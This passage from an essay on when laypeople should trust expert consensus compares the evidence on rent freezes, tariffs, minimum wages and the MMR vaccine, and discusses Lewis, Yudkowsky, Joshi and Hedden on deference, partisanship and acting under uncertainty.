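The evidence on rents is weaker than the evidence on MMR and autism, but it is of the same kind. In both cases, researchers compared groups formed by law or by families' choices, then tried to adjust for other differences. The vaccine researchers had an advantage because one child's injection doesn't affect whether another child develops autism. A rent law also affects the flats it doesn't cover, since tenants who cannot find a controlled flat look for an uncontrolled one. San Francisco has thousands of buildings but only one housing market, so the researchers had a single case for estimating the effect on the whole city.

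Vaccine researchers have also studied their question in several ways, and scientists in many countries accept the answer. Ruth is right to be more confident about MMR. The table compares both claims with three others.

| Claim | Agreement | Type of evidence | Risk of shared error | Normative content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMR does not cause autism | Close to unanimous, in many countries | Very large comparisons of children, by several methods | Low | Almost none |
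| A rent freeze would not make affordable homes easier to find | 78% of one American panel, 7% against | A shared model, and studies of a limited number of cities | Moderate | Little, until someone calls the freeze good or bad |
| Tariffs usually reduce general economic welfare | About 95%, a quarter of economists with a proviso | Theory, trade records and studies of recent tariffs | Low for the direction, higher for the size | Some, since "welfare" adds up gains and losses in money |
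| A minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers | 65%, more than half of them with a proviso | Many comparisons of places, with conflicting results | Moderate, but critics are active | Little in the claim, a lot in the policy |
| The economy will grow by 2% next year | Often only an average of different forecasts | Models and judgement | High, since the same surprise catches everyone | None |

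Martin can accept the general claim about tariffs with confidence, though not any particular figure for the damage.

Economists have no consensus on the minimum wage for a layperson to accept or reject. The claim that they have proved it destroys jobs is about thirty years out of date, and they have not proved it harmless either. Suspending judgement is sensible unless a particular minimum wage level is under discussion.

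A growth forecast deserves less trust than any other claim in the table. A layperson would do about as well without one, by expecting an ordinary year and keeping some savings in case of a bad one. She can do this without distrusting economists, most of whom would say the same about forecasts.

Noah Smith reaches a similar view of macroeconomics in his Noahpinion post *Should you trust science, or scientists?*. He suggests asking whether the experts have a reason to lie, how well tested the field is, how much of the evidence is public, and how far the experts agree. By these standards he finds little reason to doubt the COVID-19 vaccines but plenty of reason to doubt the financial risk models banks used before 2008. He also points out that the best-known economists who opposed government stimulus after the crash did not represent the profession, most of which supported a more active policy.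 Some people who think economists as a group misled them in those years are remembering the most outspoken ones.

### Good and bad reasons to make an exception

A good reason to doubt one consensus while accepting another is specific to the claim in doubt. The experts may have agreed on something narrower than what a campaigner says they agreed on, as with the 93%. Their evidence may come from only a few places or a single method. The people who paid for the research may sell the product. Or the advice may depend on a value that the layperson doesn't share, in which case she can accept the facts and reject the advice.

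Bad reasons for rejecting expert views usually apply to far more than the person wants to reject. "Economists missed the 2008 crisis" would count against economists' views on tariffs as much as on rents, and "doctors were wrong about hormones" would count against the treatment of broken legs. Citing a distinguished dissenter has the same problem.

Other reasons fail because they apply equally to the doubter. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) says that anyone who dismisses a group of experts should ask "How are you better?" Ruth may be right that political bias affects economists, but she has political opinions too, and less knowledge to correct them. Even if Martin is right that drug companies influence medical research, a company that only wants to sell its product can do so more easily if the product works, so its research still leans somewhat towards the truth. If economists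 were discredited on housing, planners and housing researchers would still be better authorities than Ruth, and she would have to find out what they think.

### Doubt is not disbelief

A good reason to doubt experts seldom justifies as strong a conclusion as the doubter wants. Suppose Ruth starts out 50% sure that a rent freeze would make affordable homes easier to find, and the economists' vote lowers this to 25%. If she then learns that every panel member is a landlord and discounts the vote completely, she should return to 50%, not rise to 80%.

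To be more than 50% confident in the freeze because of the economists' failings alone, Ruth would have to think that they are more likely to reject a true claim about rents than a false one. If they were that reliably wrong, anyone could learn the truth by believing the opposite of what they said. Landlords on the panel might conceivably be like that on one question, but a whole discipline is very unlikely to be. Ruth needs evidence about freezes to have positive confidence in this one, and her two friends' cases show only that present tenants benefit.

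Martin's starting point is different. Before anyone had studied MMR and autism, there was no particular reason to connect the two, and any given vaccine is unlikely to cause any given condition. If he discounted every study and every expert, he would return to that low probability, not to 50%. The main thing that could move him from it would be Wakefield's study of 12 children, which had no comparison group. Distrusting all medical research would therefore leave Martin with less reason to fear the vaccine than he now thinks he has.

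There is an exception when a person has other evidence that the consensus had outweighed, because that evidence can become decisive once the consensus is gone. For example, a patient may have reacted badly to a drug that her doctor assured her was harmless. If she learns that the doctor made up the assurance, she may reasonably conclude that the drug caused the reaction. Her evidence is the reaction itself, and learning of the lie only removes a reason to ignore it.

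### When beliefs match a party

Ruth could have sound reasons for each of her opinions and still have chosen them because they suit her politics. Joshi describes a way to notice this in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* He lists nine seemingly unrelated political questions, including abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. A person's view on one should therefore reveal little about their views on the others. But in a survey of 406 Americans, views on the minimum wage and on police treatment of African Americans had a correlation of 0.44, roughly as strong as the link between height and weight among male students.

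Joshi then considers a partisan who takes her party's side on everything. If she is right every time, her opponents are wrong every time. Ignorance cannot explain that, because people who guess are right about half the time. Something would have to lead her opponents to the wrong answer on a whole series of unrelated subjects, and it is hard to see what. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything and both have taken their views from the people around them. He does not think that one side simply rejects expertise, since conservatives are often closer to economists on economic policy than people on the left are.

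Brian Hedden disagrees. In *The Rational Partisan*, he imagines many people who think for themselves and are right 60% of the time on each of ten unrelated questions. Each person has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right. But any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer, at 0.4%, so the fully correct set is the most common. Independent thinkers will therefore form a cluster around the truth. Other clusters arise where people copy a leader. On this model, belonging to a cluster makes it more likely that you are right about everything, though it may still be far from certain.

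The two philosophers disagree less than this suggests. Hedden accepts that if there are two clusters and you have no evidence of which one formed around the truth, your confidence on any question that divides them should fall to about 50%. He thinks evidence about the questions themselves can break the tie. Agreement among experts should be able to do that too, provided their politics did not produce it. That is why the mostly liberal economists who rejected the rent freeze are useful to Ruth, and Danish researchers are useful to Martin.

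A person's record of accepting and rejecting experts can be tested in the same way if it is long enough. Suppose someone has a view on eight questions where experts agree, and the consensus suits her party on four of them. If her party had no influence on her, and each view was as likely to match its line as not, all eight would match only once in 256 times. With two questions, both would match once in four times. Ruth's opinions about vaccines and rents are therefore almost no evidence that she follows her party, and she would learn more by listing her views on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and trade. Martin's two opinions no longer fit a party very neatly, because the president who ordered fewer vaccine recommendations has also raised tariffs.

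Even if a person's trust in experts matched her politics perfectly, that would not prove bad faith. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that a person who cares only about the truth may still trust her own side more, because she infers that people who share her views are more likely to be right. This describes many people's reasoning fairly well, but it doesn't establish whether their side deserves that trust.

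Another test is whether Ruth would have had the same doubt if she had welcomed the finding. The San Francisco study is a good example, because its researchers used the same comparison to find both that rent control kept tenants in their homes and that landlords withdrew flats from the rental market. If Ruth quotes the first result to her friend but dismisses the second because economists can't run proper experiments, she is objecting to the result rather than the method.

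Martin can try the test on tariffs. He says he distrusts the research on MMR because nobody assigned children at random to have the vaccine. Nobody assigned countries at random to have tariffs either, and the Danish vaccine research covers far more children than there are countries for economists to compare. If his standard rules out the vaccine research, it rules out the case against tariffs even more clearly.

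### Lewis and Yudkowsky on overruling the experts

Lewis thinks that people should hardly ever trust their own judgement over that of experts. In his view, your confidence in almost any claim should reflect the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed as you to judge it, with your own impression counting no more than any one of theirs. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would settle on 60%. Adam has no better reason than the stranger to favour his own estimate, so he should settle on 60% too.

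When a layperson disagrees with an expert, their judgements do not deserve equal weight. Lewis compares the layperson's judgement to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock would not adjust its time based on the sundial. Much like Huemer, he advises believing the relevant experts when they agree and having little confidence in any answer when they don't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, argues against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He thinks the trust an institution deserves depends on what happens to people who notice its mistakes. If the price of a large company's shares is clearly wrong, anyone who notices can make money by trading, and the trading corrects the price. An amateur should therefore assume that the price is about right. By contrast, a central bank's governors earn no bonus if the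 economy does well, and outsiders who see a mistake can neither fix it nor profit much from it, so an obvious mistake could last for years.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money. He had no training in the subject, but he had read economists who said so and found their reasoning convincing. In 2013 the bank changed course under a new governor, and he cites the growth that followed as a sign that he was right.

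Yudkowsky's example is weaker than he thought. Japan's output did grow by about 2% in 2013, but it had not been falling before then, except during the global financial crisis, and its later growth looks much like its earlier growth. Inflation mostly stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target for years afterwards. Looser policy may well have helped, but the figures don't show an amateur correcting an enormous error. Nobel laureates in economics had also criticised the bank, so Yudkowsky was siding with one group of economists against an institution.

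The most useful part of Martin's case is that an official body's decisions can differ from what researchers in the field believe, and a layperson may have good reason to trust the researchers instead. For example, most of the world's vaccine researchers reject the CDC's altered page on autism, so Martin would not be arrogant to reject it too. Lewis could agree, since his rule is to follow the people who know most, whoever holds office.

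Yudkowsky's test is much less helpful to someone who wants to overrule a whole field, because people who found a mistake in economics or vaccine science would have strong reasons to announce it. An economist who showed convincingly that rent freezes increase the supply of homes might lose some friends at first but would become famous. David Card became famous for challenging the accepted view of the minimum wage, work that helped win him a Nobel prize in 2021. A researcher who proved that MMR causes autism would have the support of the health secretary and many lawyers.

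Lewis admits that his position has its own difficulty. Under his rule, people should follow the relevant experts, but it isn't always obvious who they are, so a modest person can still get something wrong by asking the wrong ones. In the early 1940s most specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was possible, while the physicists working on one knew better. Choosing between the two groups took some understanding of the subject. On rent freezes, Ruth might wonder whether housing economists know more than economists in general, and the Clark Center panel includes few specialists in housing.

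Lewis also recognises that a field would stagnate if everyone in it deferred. He suggests keeping two opinions, one based on the evidence as you see it and one that also allows for what everyone else believes. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own unorthodox theories about money but says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Ruth can likewise keep telling people what she has seen rent control do for her friends, which economists ought to hear, while accepting that the economists are probably right about supply.

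Of the two, Lewis gives laypeople the safer advice. He concedes that the best contrarians are right more often than chance predicts, but thinks that even they are wrong more often than not. His strongest claim, that your own impression deserves no more weight than one other person's, goes further than a layperson needs. She can give her own view a little extra weight where she has seen something the experts have not, and this will rarely change her conclusion.

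### Acting and voting when unsure

Sumner's remark about being a dictator also applies to voting, because a vote affects other people. When Ruth votes, her confidence in the economists matters, but so do other things.

Suppose she is sure that a freeze would help current tenants by an amount G, and thinks there is a probability p that it would also shrink the supply of homes and harm newcomers by an amount L. The freeze is worth supporting if G is greater than p × L. If p is 80%, she should oppose the freeze only if the harm would be more than 1.25 times as great as the benefit. If p is 50%, the harm would have to be more than twice as great. So if she thinks the harm would be no greater than the benefit, she can vote for the freeze even if she accepts the economists' view. If she thinks it would be three times as great, she should vote against the freeze even if she has serious doubts about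 them. Her confidence in economists can change her vote only if her estimate of the harm falls between those two levels.

She may misjudge G and L, since the only people she knows are ones who would gain.

Ruth may also be able to support a policy that works whether or not the economists are right. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the government could insure tenants against large rent increases. Taxpayers would then bear the cost instead of landlords, who would have less reason to withdraw their flats. A rent freeze that exempted new buildings would discourage construction less than one that covered every building. Either policy might protect her friends at less risk to newcomers.

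Ruth might object that she would be moderating her opinions while her opponents keep theirs. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, considers citizens who refuse to moderate how they look for evidence, and finds no fully satisfying way for others to respond to them. But Ruth's vote counts the same however sure she is. Although she would argue with somewhat less force if she moderated her opinions, she would also be less likely to vote for something that harms the people she wants to help.

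Martin has to act even if he stays unsure, since a child who waits for the MMR vaccine is unprotected against measles. He can decide without resolving his general distrust of medicine, because he only needs to judge whether this vaccine is more likely to help his child than to harm her. The evidence is strong enough to support that conclusion even if he discounts it heavily.
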